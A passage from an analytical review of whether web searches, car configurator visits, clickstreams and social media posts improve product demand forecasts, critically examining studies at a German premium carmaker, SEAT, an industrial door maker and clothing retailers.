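The part in brackets is the weight buyers give to the feature, which can change every month. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.01 and the index for fuel economy rises from 50 to 100. The weight then rises from 1.5 to 2. An economical car with a rating of 40 gains 20 points of attractiveness, while a less economical one with a rating of 20 gains 10. The increase in searches therefore moves demand towards the more economical car.

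As expected, sales depended more strongly on a car's fuel economy or acceleration when more people searched for that feature, and expensive cars lost more sales when more people searched for costs. This supports the idea that searches reflect what buyers care about, because chance correlations would be unlikely to all go in the expected direction.

Du and colleagues report that the model was substantially more accurate than versions without feature searches, including on data they had not used to estimate it. A manufacturer can also use the same few indices for its whole range, including cars that sell in small numbers, because millions of people may search for fuel economy even if hardly anyone searches for a particular car.

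The benchmark is suitable for measuring what feature searches add to this kind of model, which also accounts for advertising and incentives. But economists build such models mainly to explain how marketing affects sales, and the models don't necessarily produce the best forecasts. A production planner would want to compare the results with forecasts from exponential smoothing.

The 2015 study mentioned earlier forecast its own search data 24 months ahead, a more useful horizon than the food study's. This makes the method usable for planning, but its accuracy then depends on predicting what people will care about in two years. Searches for fuel economy fluctuated a great deal between 2004 and 2011, and a forecaster who expected the latest trend to continue could easily have been wrong.

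A manufacturer also can't use feature searches to distinguish demand for two cars with similar prices and fuel economy. That requires data in which people specify the car they want, such as completed configurations.

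## Do car configurator visits predict orders?

A planner who expects to sell 1,000 cars of one model still has to decide how many get a diesel engine, an automatic gearbox or white paint. Configurators collect information about buyers' preferences for such options before anyone signs an order. Two groups of researchers have tested how well this information predicts demand, one with orders at a German premium manufacturer and the other with sales at SEAT.

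### Why carmakers forecast variants

German premium carmakers offer, on average, more than five times as many factory-fitted options as Japanese volume brands, according to Staeblein and Aoki (2015), cited by Nahrendorf and colleagues. Each option splits demand among more variants. If a variant sells three cars a month in one country, a forecast that misses by one car is off by a third. Across thousands of variants, such errors leave some cars unsold while customers wait for others.

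How early a carmaker needs a forecast depends on the feature. SEAT builds cars for stock, which García Sánchez and colleagues attribute to its suppliers' lead times. They chose to forecast colours because the factory can change a car's colour until almost the end of production, without waiting for a spare part. A colour forecast can be useful even if it comes only a few weeks ahead. Engine forecasts probably have to come much earlier, because the factory must first make the engines or order them from a supplier.

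### What a configurator records

Fuhrmann, Schweizer and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Consumer-Generated Product-Configuration Data*, describe data that one large carmaker collected. They reconstruct seven steps, in which visitors choose the engine, the model line, the exterior colour, the rims, the upholstery, the interior trim and finally extras such as a parking assistant. If all the parts were compatible, these choices would allow about 125 quadrillion different cars.

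On three days in the first half of 2012, about 470,000 people made some 960,000 configurations, but these included only 943 different cars. Many visitors probably kept most of the default settings. Fuhrmann and colleagues could not check this because they did not know what the defaults were. Defaults are a problem for forecasting because if a maker changes the default colour from white to grey, the number of grey configurations will jump even though nobody's taste has changed.

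Configurations also outnumber visitors, who made about two each in these data. Someone who compares four versions of a car will usually buy one at most.

Forecasters can count either visits or completed configurations. At SEAT, according to García Sánchez and colleagues, visitors choose the model, then the trim level, engine, colour and wheels, upholstery and any extra packages. Someone who leaves after choosing the engine counts as a visitor but has not revealed a preferred colour. In *The Importance of Analyzing Configurator Usage Data to Leverage Product Innovation*, Blazek and Pilsl (2020) analysed 16 configurators in other industries, for products such as food, clothing and household goods, all built with their own company's software. Customers started 217,476 configurations in 2019 and finished 8.56% of them. The share finished ranged from 0.68% to 41.63% across the configurators, so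 a product with more starts can have fewer finished configurations.

Configurations also far outnumber car sales. *Analyzing Car Configurator Impact Through Genetic Algorithm from a Regional Perspective* (García-Sánchez, Vilasís-Cardona and colleagues, 2023) gives weekly averages for six Spanish regions, which add up to about 24,800 configurations and 724 sales, or 34 configurations per sale. The ratio was 11 in one region and 56 in another, so a forecaster who applied the overall ratio everywhere would expect far too many sales in some regions and far too few in others. SEAT also cannot check which configurations led to a purchase, because visitors do not log in.

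### A test with 4,386 series of orders

Nahrendorf and colleagues ran the largest test so far, using 12 years of monthly orders for one brand. They do not name the manufacturer, but three of the four researchers list BMW as an affiliation. The orders covered 501 product types in 23 markets, which gave 4,386 series because the manufacturer did not sell every type in every market.

The forecasts come from a rolling-origin test in which the models were retrained at each origin, and each forecast covers the next six months. All seven test windows fall in the twelfth year, so the first covers months 1 to 6, the second months 2 to 7 and the last months 7 to 12. Neighbouring windows share five months, so the seven together contain little more information than two separate half-years.

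The forecasts come from boosted trees, the gradient boosting method used in the fashion study. One tree might separate variants with more than 500 configurator visits a month from the rest, and then new variants from old ones. Each resulting group gets its own adjustment to the forecast.

The researchers used these trees in several ways. The direct method trains a separate model for each month of the horizon. One model, for example, predicts orders six months ahead from the data the company has today. The recursive method uses a single model that forecasts one month ahead, then uses that forecast as an input for the next month, as an AR model can. This method also needs forecasts of any other inputs whose future values are unknown.

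Their most accurate model for product types, measured by squared error, averages direct and recursive forecasts from models trained on different groups of series. It groups the series in three ways, by body type, by market and by cluster of markets with similar demand. The final forecast for an estate car in Spain would therefore be the average of six forecasts: a direct and a recursive one from each of the models for estate cars, for Spain and for Spain's cluster of markets.

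Each model could use past orders, the age of the product, prices, dealer stock, backorders, sales targets and economic data. The online data were configurator visits, mainly as three-month averages. Another input was average visits multiplied by average orders, so that extra visits could count for more if a variant already sold well. The researchers compared forecasts with and without the online data.

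### How much the visits helped

The error measure is the same as in the fashion study, the sum of the absolute errors divided by total demand. The table shows the average error without online data and how much it changed when the researchers added that data.

| Model | Level | Error without online data | Change with online data | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Product type | 0.833 | −0.058 | −7.0% |
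| Direct | Product type | 1.015 | −0.022 | −2.2% |
| Direct | Product line | 0.862 | −0.012 | −1.4% |
| Recursive | Product type | 1.229 | −0.010 | −0.8% |
| Recursive | Product line | 0.950 | −0.010 | −1.1% |

The pooled model's errors added up to 83.3% of orders when it didn't use online data and 77.5% when it did. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, or 7% of the original error (0.058 ÷ 0.833). Nahrendorf and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 5.8%, which understates the relative improvement.

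Suppose customers in one market order 120 cars of a variant over six months. At these average error rates, the monthly forecast errors would add up to about 100 cars without online data and 93 with it. The forecast is still poor, but reducing the error by seven cars on each of hundreds of variants could be worth a lot to a manufacturer that already has the data.

The confidence interval for the pooled model's gain, 2.7 to 8.9 points, is probably too narrow because the statistical model does not account for the five months that neighbouring test windows share. In a second test, based on the ranks of the differences, the effect for the pooled model was only 0.12, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.5 as large. The effect was above 0.7 for the direct and recursive models at the same level. The pooled model may therefore have improved a great deal in some cases and little or not at all in others,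 while the other two improved slightly but more consistently.

It is unclear why online data helped the pooled model most. One possible reason is that the pooled model includes models for single markets, which can each learn how many visits usually correspond to an order in that market. If this ratio varies between countries as much as it does between SEAT's Spanish regions, visits may be less useful to a model trained on all markets together.

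The researchers also conclude that the gains depend on the market and the period. Their statistical analysis does not establish this, because it allows the average error to differ by market and period but estimates a single effect of online data for all of them.

Unlike many of the search studies, this one included suitable benchmarks, among them the naive forecast, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. For product types, the pooled model's scaled squared-error measure was 22% lower than that of ARIMA, the best of the simple methods. In a separate comparison, the pooled model's percentage error was 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for the average of the last two months' orders. (The 69.5% differs from the figure in the table above, probably because the researchers averaged the errors differently.) The 15-point lead over the two-month average is much larger than the 5.8 points gained from online data,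 so most of the pooled model's advantage probably comes from its other inputs and the way it combines forecasts.

On this percentage measure, a simple average of the direct, recursive and mixed tree models did even better, with an error of 65.4%. A company that cares about the number of misallocated cars might prefer this average to the pooled model, but the study does not report how much the online data contributed to its forecast.

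### Why a higher correlation did not mean a larger gain

Visits explained more of the variance in orders for product lines (47%) than for product types (30%), but forecasts improved most for product types.

Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different models. The pooled model gained 5.8 points for product types, but Nahrendorf and colleagues had too little data to run it at higher levels, so its gain for product lines is unknown. The direct model gained 2.2 points for product types and 1.2 for product lines, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The recursive model gained 1.0 point at both levels.

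The higher correlation for product lines brought no larger gain, probably because past orders already contain much of what visits explain. Suppose past orders explain 80% of the variance for product lines, including 45 of the 47 percentage points that visits explain. Adding visits then raises the total only to 82%. For product types, suppose past orders explain 50%, including 24 of the 30 points that visits explain. Adding visits then raises the total to 56%, a gain three times as large despite the weaker correlation.

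This overlap is likely to be larger for product lines, because their orders are less erratic. A single variant might sell seven cars one month and two the next, which makes its past orders much less informative, and a few hundred configurator visits may be a steadier measure of its popularity.

Differences in country size could also inflate the 47%. A large country has more visits and more orders than a small one, so a regression across countries would show a strong relationship even if changes in visits within each country did not predict orders there. The study does not report whether the regression adjusted for these differences.

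### Why there was no gain for the whole brand

Adding online data made no significant difference for product clusters (groups of product lines), whole markets or the brand as a whole. Nahrendorf and colleagues offer two explanations. Aggregation may dilute the information in online behaviour, and the configurator data begin only in the ninth of the 12 years, so they overlap little with the order history.

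Dilution is only partly convincing as an explanation. Suppose visits for the petrol version of a car fall from 300 to 200 while visits for the hybrid rise from 100 to 200. The total stays at 400, so it doesn't show this shift, which would help to forecast orders for each version. But a forecast of total orders doesn't need that information, and a general rise in interest would still show up in the total. Dilution also fits badly with the stronger correlation for product lines, because aggregating types into lines should have weakened it.

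The short history is a more plausible explanation for the highest levels. The models trained on years 1 to 11 but had real visit data only for the last three. The researchers entered −1 for missing values, including those in the first eight years. This gap exists at all levels, but the models have many more series to learn from at the lower ones. The table multiplies the number of series by 36 months to give the maximum number of monthly observations with visit data.

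| Level | Series | Observations with visits, at most | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 1 | 36 | No |
| Market | 23 | 828 | No |
| Product cluster in a market | 115 | 4,140 | No |
| Product line in a market | 412 | 14,832 | Yes |
| Product type in a market | 4,386 | 157,896 | Yes |

Thirty-six months are very few for a model that chooses among dozens of variables, and they include each calendar month only three times. This explanation is weaker for the 115 cluster-level series, because a boosted-tree model can learn a good deal from a few thousand observations.

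Configurator data may also add little when past orders already predict new ones well. For the whole brand, a naive forecast that repeated last month's figure had an error of 15.6% and beat all the boosted-tree models.

The test may also be too weak. The brand level has one series and seven overlapping windows, so even a useful improvement might not be statistically significant. Nahrendorf and colleagues do not report effect sizes for the three highest levels, so their result does not rule out a gain of one or two points there, like the gains for product lines.

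The manufacturer could forecast orders for every product type with and without visits, then add up each set of forecasts. If the total with visits were closer to the brand's actual orders, the visits would contain useful information about the brand after all. Repeating the original test in a few years would also help, since the lack of history would be less of a problem by then.

### One month ahead and six months ahead

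The importance of configurator visits also depends on the forecast horizon. Nahrendorf and colleagues measured this importance using SHAP, a method that divides each forecast into contributions from the model's inputs. Suppose the average forecast is 20 cars and the forecast for one variant is 26. SHAP might explain the difference by attributing +4 to recent orders, +3 to configurator visits and −1 to the variant's age.

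For forecasts one month ahead, the most important inputs were recent orders, the product's age, backorders and dealer stock, while configurator visits contributed little. For forecasts six months ahead, visits were among the most important inputs, along with the company's sales targets, orders it had already committed to and another measure of the product's age.

The researchers explain this by the lag between online interest and the order. A lag is plausible, but six months is long, especially since the data cover orders and so exclude delivery times. The imaginary buyer in the first section ordered five weeks after completing a configuration. Perhaps visits matter at six months partly because they measure slow changes in a variant's popularity, and partly because last month's orders are less useful for forecasting that far ahead. Visits could then add more to the forecast even if they are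 no more informative than at shorter horizons.

SHAP also shows how much an input moves the forecasts, not whether it makes them more accurate, and an input can move them in the wrong direction. The analysis comes from the direct model for product types, and the study does not report separately how much online data reduced the error one month and six months ahead. Its evidence that visits are more useful at longer horizons is therefore indirect. A company could test this directly by calculating the reduction in error for each month of the horizon.

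If the pattern is right, it is useful for production planning, because a maker can still change the number of engines it orders six months before it needs them. Most of the search studies found a signal with much less lead time. However, managers may already look at configurator data when they set the sales targets. Some of the information in the visits could then reach the forecast through the targets, and comparing forecasts with and without online data would understate the visits' value.

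### Colours at SEAT

García Sánchez and colleagues used configurator data to predict car demand in a study covering four SEAT models in Spain over 149 weeks, from April 2017 to February 2020. Three years after that study appeared, Nahrendorf and colleagues incorrectly wrote that no earlier research had done so.

The researchers found the delay of one to six months between completed configurations and sales by shifting the two series against each other by up to 52 weeks. The pattern appeared for whole models and, more clearly, for individual colours. The correlation for whole models was positive but weaker than they had expected.

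These correlations describe the delay reasonably well but are weak evidence that visits improve a forecast. They do not control for past sales, and a model launch can raise both visits and sales for months. The relationship between total visits and total sales was also unstable. From 2018 to 2019, visits for the four models fell by about 40%, while sales fell by only 10%.

The forecasting test is more relevant. The researchers divided the data into five six-month periods, trained forecasting models on the first four and a half months of each and tested them on the last six weeks or so. They compared models that used only past sales (ARIMA and boosted trees) with models that also used configurator data (boosted trees and a multivariate relative of ARIMA). Boosted trees with configurator data did best for most car models and periods.

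The researchers forecast the share of each week's sales that went to each colour, and measured accuracy as the correlation between the forecast and actual shares, multiplied by 100. The headline improvement of up to 25 points is a rise in this score, for example from 60 to 85, not a 25% cut in forecast error. The largest gain was for one model in one period, while the average gains for the four models ranged from about 10 to 13 points.

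A forecast can have a perfect correlation with the actual colour mix and still be wrong:

| Colour | Actual share | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 40% |
| Grey | 30% | 28% |
| Red | 10% | 16% |
| Blue | 10% | 16% |

The correlation is exactly 1, because every forecast share is the same fraction of the way from the average share (25%) to the actual one. But if the factory builds 1,000 cars with this mix, it will have 100 too few white cars and 60 too many each of red and blue. The correlation also doesn't reflect total sales, so a forecast with the right shares and twice the right volume would still have a correlation of 1.

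The study also reports errors in numbers of cars. The average error was between 0.25 and 7.5 cars a week lower with the best method than with the worst. The two methods can differ in more than their use of configurator data, so this gap doesn't measure the data's contribution. The fairest comparison would be between boosted trees with and without the visits, which are otherwise identical.

The benchmarks are also weaker than those in the German study. They include neither a naive forecast nor exponential smoothing, and a model trained on about 20 weeks of data cannot capture a yearly seasonal pattern. The most obvious benchmark for a colour mix assumes that next week's shares will equal the average of the past few weeks. If half of all buyers chose white last month, about half will probably choose it this month. The study does not show whether configurator data can improve on this benchmark.

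Another weakness is that the researchers forecast only colours that sold at least once during the test period, which a planner cannot know in advance. This rule applies to every method, but it may favour those that use configurator data, because it removes colours that many people looked at and nobody bought. Such colours existed because visitors could configure variants of one model during its launch that were not yet on sale.

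The choice of lags may favour the configurator data even more. For the boosted trees, García Sánchez and colleagues tried every possible combination of lags and kept the one with the lowest error. They do not describe using a separate set of weeks for this. If they used the test weeks, the models with visits had a large advantage. With 20 possible lags for sales and 20 for visits, there are 20 versions of a model using sales alone and 400 versions of a model using both. The best of 400 versions will usually have a lower error than the best of 20, even if the visit data are pure noise.

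The training periods were also short compared with the delays at which the researchers had found the strongest correlations. A model with 20 weeks of training data cannot use a six-month delay, and a four-month delay leaves it only a few weeks to learn from. The forecasts therefore mainly tested the shorter of these delays.

The SEAT study makes it plausible that configurations help predict demand for colours, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much they improve a forecast. The German study gives a more reliable estimate, although it used visits, which may be a noisier signal than SEAT's completed configurations. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of data in the same forecasting model.

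### Looking for likely buyers in the clicks

If only a few per cent of configurations lead to a sale, a forecaster might do better by counting only the visitors who are likely to buy. García Sánchez, Vilasís Cardona and colleagues tried to identify these visitors in SEAT's data in *Data Mining Car Configurator Clickstream Data to Identify Potential Consumers* (2023). They point out that people often configure one car and then buy a different one at the dealer, and that nobody records these changes.

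The researchers could not follow individual buyers, so they looked for the kinds of visits that correlated best with total sales. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of rules for selecting visits, keeps those that work best, and combines and slightly alters them to produce the next generation. In the regional study, a rule could select, for example, visits from Madrid on Sundays in which people configured a red car with a certain engine and trim level.

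The selected visits correlated more strongly with sales than all visits together did. The most common features in the sales and website data were not necessarily the best signs of a likely buyer. This could be useful for advertising, but the higher correlation was almost guaranteed because an algorithm had searched for visits that would produce it.

The regional study shows how serious this problem can be. García-Sánchez and colleagues assumed an eight-week delay between visits and sales and ran the algorithm separately for each of the six regions. The fit, which has a maximum of 100, rose from about 30 with all local visits to between 96 and 99 with the selected ones. Each solution contained 150 rules, roughly one for every week of data, and the algorithm went through 200 generations of 300 solutions. With that many rules and solutions to try, it could probably have matched almost any series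 of sales, and the study reports no test on later weeks.

The rules also look rather random. Only 7% to 29% of them used visits from the region whose sales the algorithm was trying to match, although one would expect most of them to do so. If the algorithm had picked provinces at random, each region's share would reflect how many provinces it contains, and the six shares would add up to about 100%, close to the actual total of 98%. García-Sánchez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that visits have a similar effect on sales wherever they come from, but it is at least as likely that most of the rules matched sales by chance.

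SEAT could settle this by choosing the rules with data through 2018 and checking how well the selected visits predict sales in 2019. If the fit fell back to around 30, the rules would have no value for finding buyers.

*A First Proposal Towards Anticipatory Shipping Implementation In Automotive Manufacturing* (García Sánchez, 2024), a doctoral thesis written with SEAT, goes further by using the selected data to change the features of cars already in the production pipeline. The changes brought the mix of cars in stock closer to the expected demand. This usefully shows how a factory could act on the signal, but the expected demand is itself a forecast. To test the changes, SEAT would have to check whether the altered cars sold faster than they would have with their original features.

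## What do other site visits, reviews and social media add?

Many manufacturers outside the car industry also show their products online but sell them by phone or through dealers. In an online shop, a customer may buy minutes after the first click, leaving the seller no time to change its production. When the sale happens offline, weeks or months can pass between the visit and the order. The seller can use that time only if it knows which kinds of visitors go on to buy.

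### A maker of industrial doors

Huang and Van Mieghem (2014), in *Clickstream Data and Inventory Management*, matched website visits to orders at a US manufacturer of roll-up doors for industrial buildings. A door costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and the website shows no prices. Visitors do not log in, but the site records their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. About 82% of visits came from addresses registered to companies, whose names the researchers could look up in the sales records. They dropped the other 18%, which came from internet providers such as Comcast and may include people browsing at home.

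The matched data cover 5,185 companies, which made 9,694 visits between August 2006 and February 2008. All visits from one company count as visits by one customer, because the address doesn't show who at the company was browsing. About 1.5% of the companies ordered a door by November 2008. On average they ordered 89 days after their last visit, and the longest gap was 438 days.

Huang and Van Mieghem used a logistic regression to estimate each company's chance of ordering from the visitor's characteristics. A second visit was associated with about 20% higher odds of an order, and viewing the distributors' contact page with roughly four times the odds. Companies that had bought before had about 35 times the odds of ordering, other things being equal. The number of visits still helped to predict orders after the model accounted for past purchases.

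Frequent visitors also ordered sooner, by roughly two weeks for each extra visit. This may partly result from how the researchers measured the delay. They counted the days from the last visit, and a company that visits often is likely to have visited recently.

To check the predictions, the researchers estimated the model on a random half of the companies and applied it to the other half. The predicted share of buyers was 6.5% higher than the actual share. (They give the shares as 15.61% and 14.65%, but since only 1.5% of the companies ordered, the decimal points are probably in the wrong place.) This is an easy test, because someone who ignored the clicks and assumed that both halves contained the same share of buyers would probably have come close too. A harder test would check whether the companies with the highest predicted chances were the ones that bought.

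### What the visits save in stock

The doors contain a patented part that the manufacturer orders from Europe every three months. The part takes three months to arrive, but customers get their doors within two weeks, so the manufacturer has to order the part before it knows who will buy.

In their stock model, Huang and Van Mieghem ignored companies with fewer than four visits, because these almost never bought. About 50 companies with four or more visits appear each quarter, and each has an 8.3% chance of ordering in the next quarter. If 60 such companies visit this quarter, the manufacturer can expect about five orders from them in the next (60 × 0.083). If only 36 visit, it can expect about three.

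Using the visits reduced the variance of demand from 4.76 to 4.04. The standard deviation, which is closer to the size of a typical miss, fell by 8%, from 2.18 doors to 2.01. The researchers assumed that keeping a customer waiting costs ten times as much as holding a spare part. On that assumption, using the visits saved 4.6% a year, and most other assumptions also gave savings above 3%. But about a fifth of buyers had left no identifiable visits. Including their orders reduced the saving to 2.84%, which is the more realistic figure for the whole business.

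The saving is small because the manufacturer needs spare parts either way. With these costs, a standard formula for safety stock gives about 2.9 spare parts without the visit data and 2.7 with it.

Even 2.84% may be too high, because it was calculated rather than observed after a change in the manufacturer's ordering. The calculation also compares using clicks with a weak alternative, which assumes the same distribution of demand every quarter. A forecast from past orders might have caught some of the changes that the clicks did. Huang and Van Mieghem did no time-series analysis because their data covered such a short period. However, their model lets each customer buy only one door, which they argue makes the estimated value of the clicks too low.

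### Hotels and online shops

Hotels already know how many rooms guests have booked, so online data are useful only if they add information that the bookings lack. The evidence that they do is mixed and comes mostly from searches. All 16 studies of services that Schaer and colleagues reviewed, most of them about tourism, used search data. Pan and colleagues (2012) forecast demand for hotel rooms more accurately with online data, but Pan and Yang (2016) found no significant difference. Rivera (2016) beat a benchmark 12 months ahead but not at shorter horizons, and the Holt-Winters method did better than the forecasts with internet data.

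Clicks can also help online shops identify substitutes. If many people look at the same two kettles before buying one, some buyers will probably take the other when their first choice sells out. A forecast from each kettle's own past sales would miss this shift. Carnegie Mellon University describes a method by Jiang and co-authors that estimates this kind of substitution from clicks and produces more accurate demand forecasts.

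### Measuring volume and sentiment

Unlike site visits, posts and reviews contain opinions. Moe, Netzer and Schweidel describe three common measures of product ratings in *Social Media Analytics*. Volume is the number of ratings, valence is how favourable they are, and variance is how much they differ. If one camera gets ten four-star ratings and another gets five three-star and five five-star ratings, both have a volume of 10 and an average rating of 4, but the variance is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

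Researchers can also measure how widely people discuss a product. Godes and Mayzlin (2004) studied online conversations about television programmes and calculated their entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first newsgroup's share of all posts about a programme, p₂ is the second's, and so on. Entropy is 0 if all the posts appear in one newsgroup, and log 4, or about 1.39, if they are spread evenly over four. Programmes with higher entropy had higher ratings, perhaps because the conversation reached a broader audience.

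Forum posts and Facebook comments usually have no stars, so software has to estimate their sentiment (another word for valence) from the text. The simplest method counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. If 60 posts about a brand contain positive words and 40 contain negative ones, the ratio of positive to negative posts is 1.5. Other programs are trained on posts that people have labelled. Both methods make mistakes. Moe and colleagues point out that "high" is good for a share price but bad for blood pressure, and Schaer and colleagues add that current methods still handle sarcasm poorly. A single score can also hide which features people like, so Lau and colleagues (2017) suggest scoring each feature separately, such as a phone's battery and its screen.

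Average sentiment can change because of where people post or who posts, even if nobody changes their mind. Moe and colleagues report that opinions on forums tend to be more negative than those on blogs. If 100 forum posts average three stars and 100 blog posts average four, the overall average is 3.5. With 300 such forum posts, it falls to 3.25. Ratings of a product also tend to decline over time. One explanation is that frequent, critical posters enjoy disagreement, while more satisfied customers stop posting when an argument starts. A forecaster who interprets this decline as falling demand could order too little stock.

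### A clothing retailer's Facebook page

In *The Operational Value of Social Media Information*, Cui, Gallino and colleagues (2018) forecast an online clothing retailer's daily sales by combining its records of sales, advertising and promotions with public data from Facebook. According to SmartCompany, an Australian business news site, the retailer's page had more than 300,000 followers, and software classed each comment as positive, negative or neutral.

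The most accurate method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data.

| Forecast | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|
| The retailer's own | 11.97% |
| Random forest without Facebook data | 7.21% |
| Random forest with Facebook data | 5.73% |

The best forecast had less than half the error of the retailer's own, but most of the improvement came from replacing the retailer's method, which removed 4.76 percentage points of error. Adding Facebook data removed another 1.48. Antonio Moreno, one of the researchers, told SmartCompany that "the first step should be having better methods". Some of the poorer models were less accurate than the baseline even with the Facebook data.

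Schaer and colleagues' objection that the study gives too little detail about how the retailer made its forecast therefore applies mainly to the first step. The two random forests differ only in the Facebook data, which reduced the error by about 20%. Across horizons, the gains ranged from 13% to 23%. The version without Facebook data already included advertising and promotions, so the comments were not simply a substitute for the retailer's marketing calendar. The study is therefore some of the better evidence that social media can improve a forecast. However, a daily sales forecast mainly helps a retailer plan packing and deliveries, because the retailer has usually ordered the clothes long before.

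*Unveiling the power of social networks in demand prediction* also found that a year of daily Facebook likes, comments and shares significantly improved demand predictions for one fast-fashion retailer's sneakers in two colours. The study covered only two products, so it is weak evidence of how often this would work across a shop's whole range.

### Colours and jeans before the season

A clothing company benefits much more from a signal that arrives before its first order. *The Value of Social Media Data in Fashion Forecasting* (2023) tested data from Twitter and Google searches at three multinational retailers, two selling clothes and one selling shoes. The researchers forecast demand for colours and for different fits of jeans months before the season. Youran Fu, one of the researchers, calls the first shipment "arguably the most important decision for fashion retailers" in INFORMS's *The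 Predictive Power of Social Media*.

The forecasts had errors 24% to 57% lower than those from the retailers' current practice. These gains are among the largest in this field, and they come at a useful horizon. But the benchmark has the same problem as the clothing retailer's own forecast. The researchers also used machine learning models, which might have beaten current practice without any data from Twitter or Google. At Cui and colleagues' retailer, about a quarter of the total improvement came from Facebook. If social media and searches contributed the same share here, they would account for only about 6 to 14 percentage points of the improvement.

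That would still be much better than the results for Nunalie, where 28 weeks of searches did not improve the best model. One reason could be that colours and fits are broader categories than single garments, so their sales are less erratic. People on Twitter may also say which colour they like, while someone who searches for "red dress" may just need one for a party.

### Forum posts about 23 car brands

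*Using Forums and Search for Sales Prediction of High-Involvement Products* (Geva, Oestreicher-Singer and colleagues, 2015) compared how well forum posts and searches forecast monthly US sales for 23 car brands one month ahead. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave the team access to its index of English-language discussion forums.

Their benchmark used recent sales, sales in the same month a year earlier, petrol prices and a survey of consumer confidence. They then added the number of forum posts mentioning the brand, the ratio of posts with positive words to posts with negative words, and Google searches. They estimated the models on 24 months of data at a time and tested them on each month of 2010. The table shows how many percentage points each set of data took off the mean percentage error.

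| Data added to the benchmark | With one monthly lag | With two monthly lags |
|---|---|---|
| Forum mentions | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Forum mentions and sentiment | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Searches | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Mentions, sentiment and searches | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With one lag, searches alone helped about as much as mentions and sentiment together, and using all three helped most, so posts and searches seem to contain different information. But all these gains are small. For a brand that sells 20,000 cars a month, 0.67 points is 134 cars. Using three or more months of data made the forecasts worse.

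Searches added more to the forum data for cheaper brands (0.41 points) than for expensive ones (0.20 points, which was not significant). Geva and colleagues had expected this because people like to talk about prestigious cars. Relative to their sales, premium brands had 2.1 times as many forum mentions as other brands.

Like Varian and Choi, Geva and colleagues did not compare their regressions with exponential smoothing, so the table does not show whether the best regression beats a good forecast from past sales. The regressions also forecast only one month ahead, which limits their use in production planning.

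### Does sentiment add to volume?

In the car data, sentiment reduced the error by another 0.14 points with one lag and 0.21 with two. These gains are slightly larger than those from forum mentions, but Geva and colleagues do not report a significance test for this step alone. Their word lists are crude, so better software might produce larger gains.

Studies of films disagree about whether sales are linked to the valence of posts, meaning how favourable they are. Geva and colleagues cite two studies, Liu (2006) and Duan and colleagues (2008), that found a link between sales and the number of posts but not their valence. Two later ones, Chintagunta and colleagues (2011) and Rui and colleagues (2012), found that valence did matter. The later researchers attribute the difference to their methods. Rui and colleagues, for example, measured valence with software instead of using people's ratings.

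*Investigation of Social Media Metrics With Respect to Demand Modeling* (Badulescu, Cañas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split across products. Pai and Liu (2018) got their most accurate car sales forecasts by combining Twitter sentiment with past sales and stock market values. However, Arias and colleagues (2013) found that Twitter sentiment did not improve predictions of film revenue, although the number of tweets was significantly related to revenue.

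Sentiment probably improves demand forecasts in some markets, but the gain is often small. Counting posts is cheaper and less prone to error than measuring sentiment, so a company could start with post volume and add sentiment only if it improves the forecast on new data.

The case for product reviews is weaker than the number of positive results suggests. Schaer and colleagues point out that See-To and Ngai (2016) used reviews to nowcast fashion sales, and that Schneider and Gupta (2016) also used data from the period they were forecasting. Lau and colleagues, who studied electronic products, compared only models that included online data. These studies may have found useful signals, but they do not show how much reviews would improve a forecast that a shop could make in advance.

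### Shares of 63 corporate videos

Schaer and colleagues tested social media data against a wider range of benchmarks by forecasting views of companies' YouTube videos rather than purchases. Shares should be especially useful for forecasting views, because people who share a video send others directly to it.

Between March 2015 and April 2016, the researchers' software recorded video views every 15 minutes, along with shares on Facebook, Twitter, Google+ and LinkedIn. They started with the 300 videos shared most on Facebook and kept 63 with enough data. They compared models that included share counts to models that used only past views, using the same method as for the 78 video games. The table gives errors relative to the naive forecast, so lower is better.

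| Model | Daily data, 1 day ahead | Daily data, 6 days ahead | Hourly data, 1 hour ahead | Hourly data, 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on all networks (ARX) | 1.185 | 1.295 | 1.021 | 1.029 |
| Facebook shares only (ARX) | 1.184 | 1.290 | 0.981 | 1.018 |
| No shares (AR) | 1.187 | 1.251 | 0.941 | 0.939 |
| ARIMA | 1.108 | 1.078 | 0.935 | 0.871 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.082 | 1.075 | 0.942 | 0.856 |
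| Naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The daily results use a window of 20 days and the hourly results a window of 120 hours. In the daily data, the naive forecast was significantly better than every other method. Adding shares improved the AR model by about 2% on average over all the daily tests, but this difference was not significant. In the hourly data, adding shares made the AR model worse in every test. When forecasting 24 hours ahead, exponential smoothing had a 16% lower error than the Facebook model.

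During the first 2.5% of a video's total views, adding Facebook shares to the AR model reduced its error by about 1%, but the naive forecast was still more accurate. Adding shares did not improve the AR model in later stages of the video's life.

These results do not rule out a very short lead. If most of a person's friends watch a shared video within minutes, an hourly model can barely use the share to predict their views. The data were also noisy, since Google sometimes revised view counts downwards and server failures left gaps that the researchers had to fill. But a company collecting such data would face similar problems. The experiment is good evidence that a close connection between two online activities is not enough to improve a forecast.

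### When the signal comes from paid advertising

Badulescu and colleagues studied a company that launches two new promotional products every year for Father's Day. They grouped Facebook's measures by marketing purpose and compared how well each group explained short-term demand at different lags. Measures generated by paid advertising were the best predictors.

The number of clicks on a company's adverts can reflect both customers' interest and the company's own spending. Suppose a company pays Facebook to show an advert 100,000 times and 1% of those views lead to a click, which gives 1,000 clicks. The number of clicks would double if the company paid for twice as many views and the click rate stayed the same, or if the click rate rose to 2% with the same number of views. Only the second increase would show that people are more interested in the product, but a model that uses only the number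 of clicks cannot distinguish between the two.

Paid clicks can improve a forecast in the first case because advertising may increase sales. As with film studios, a fair benchmark would include the advertising budget, which the company knows before anyone clicks. If clicks still improve the forecast, they contain information about customers that the budget doesn't. Otherwise, the company can forecast from its budget without the Facebook data. Using clicks per view alongside the budget would also help separate customers' interest from the amount of advertising.

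Timing matters here too, because a company that has to order its Father's Day products in February cannot base that order on clicks from adverts it runs in June.

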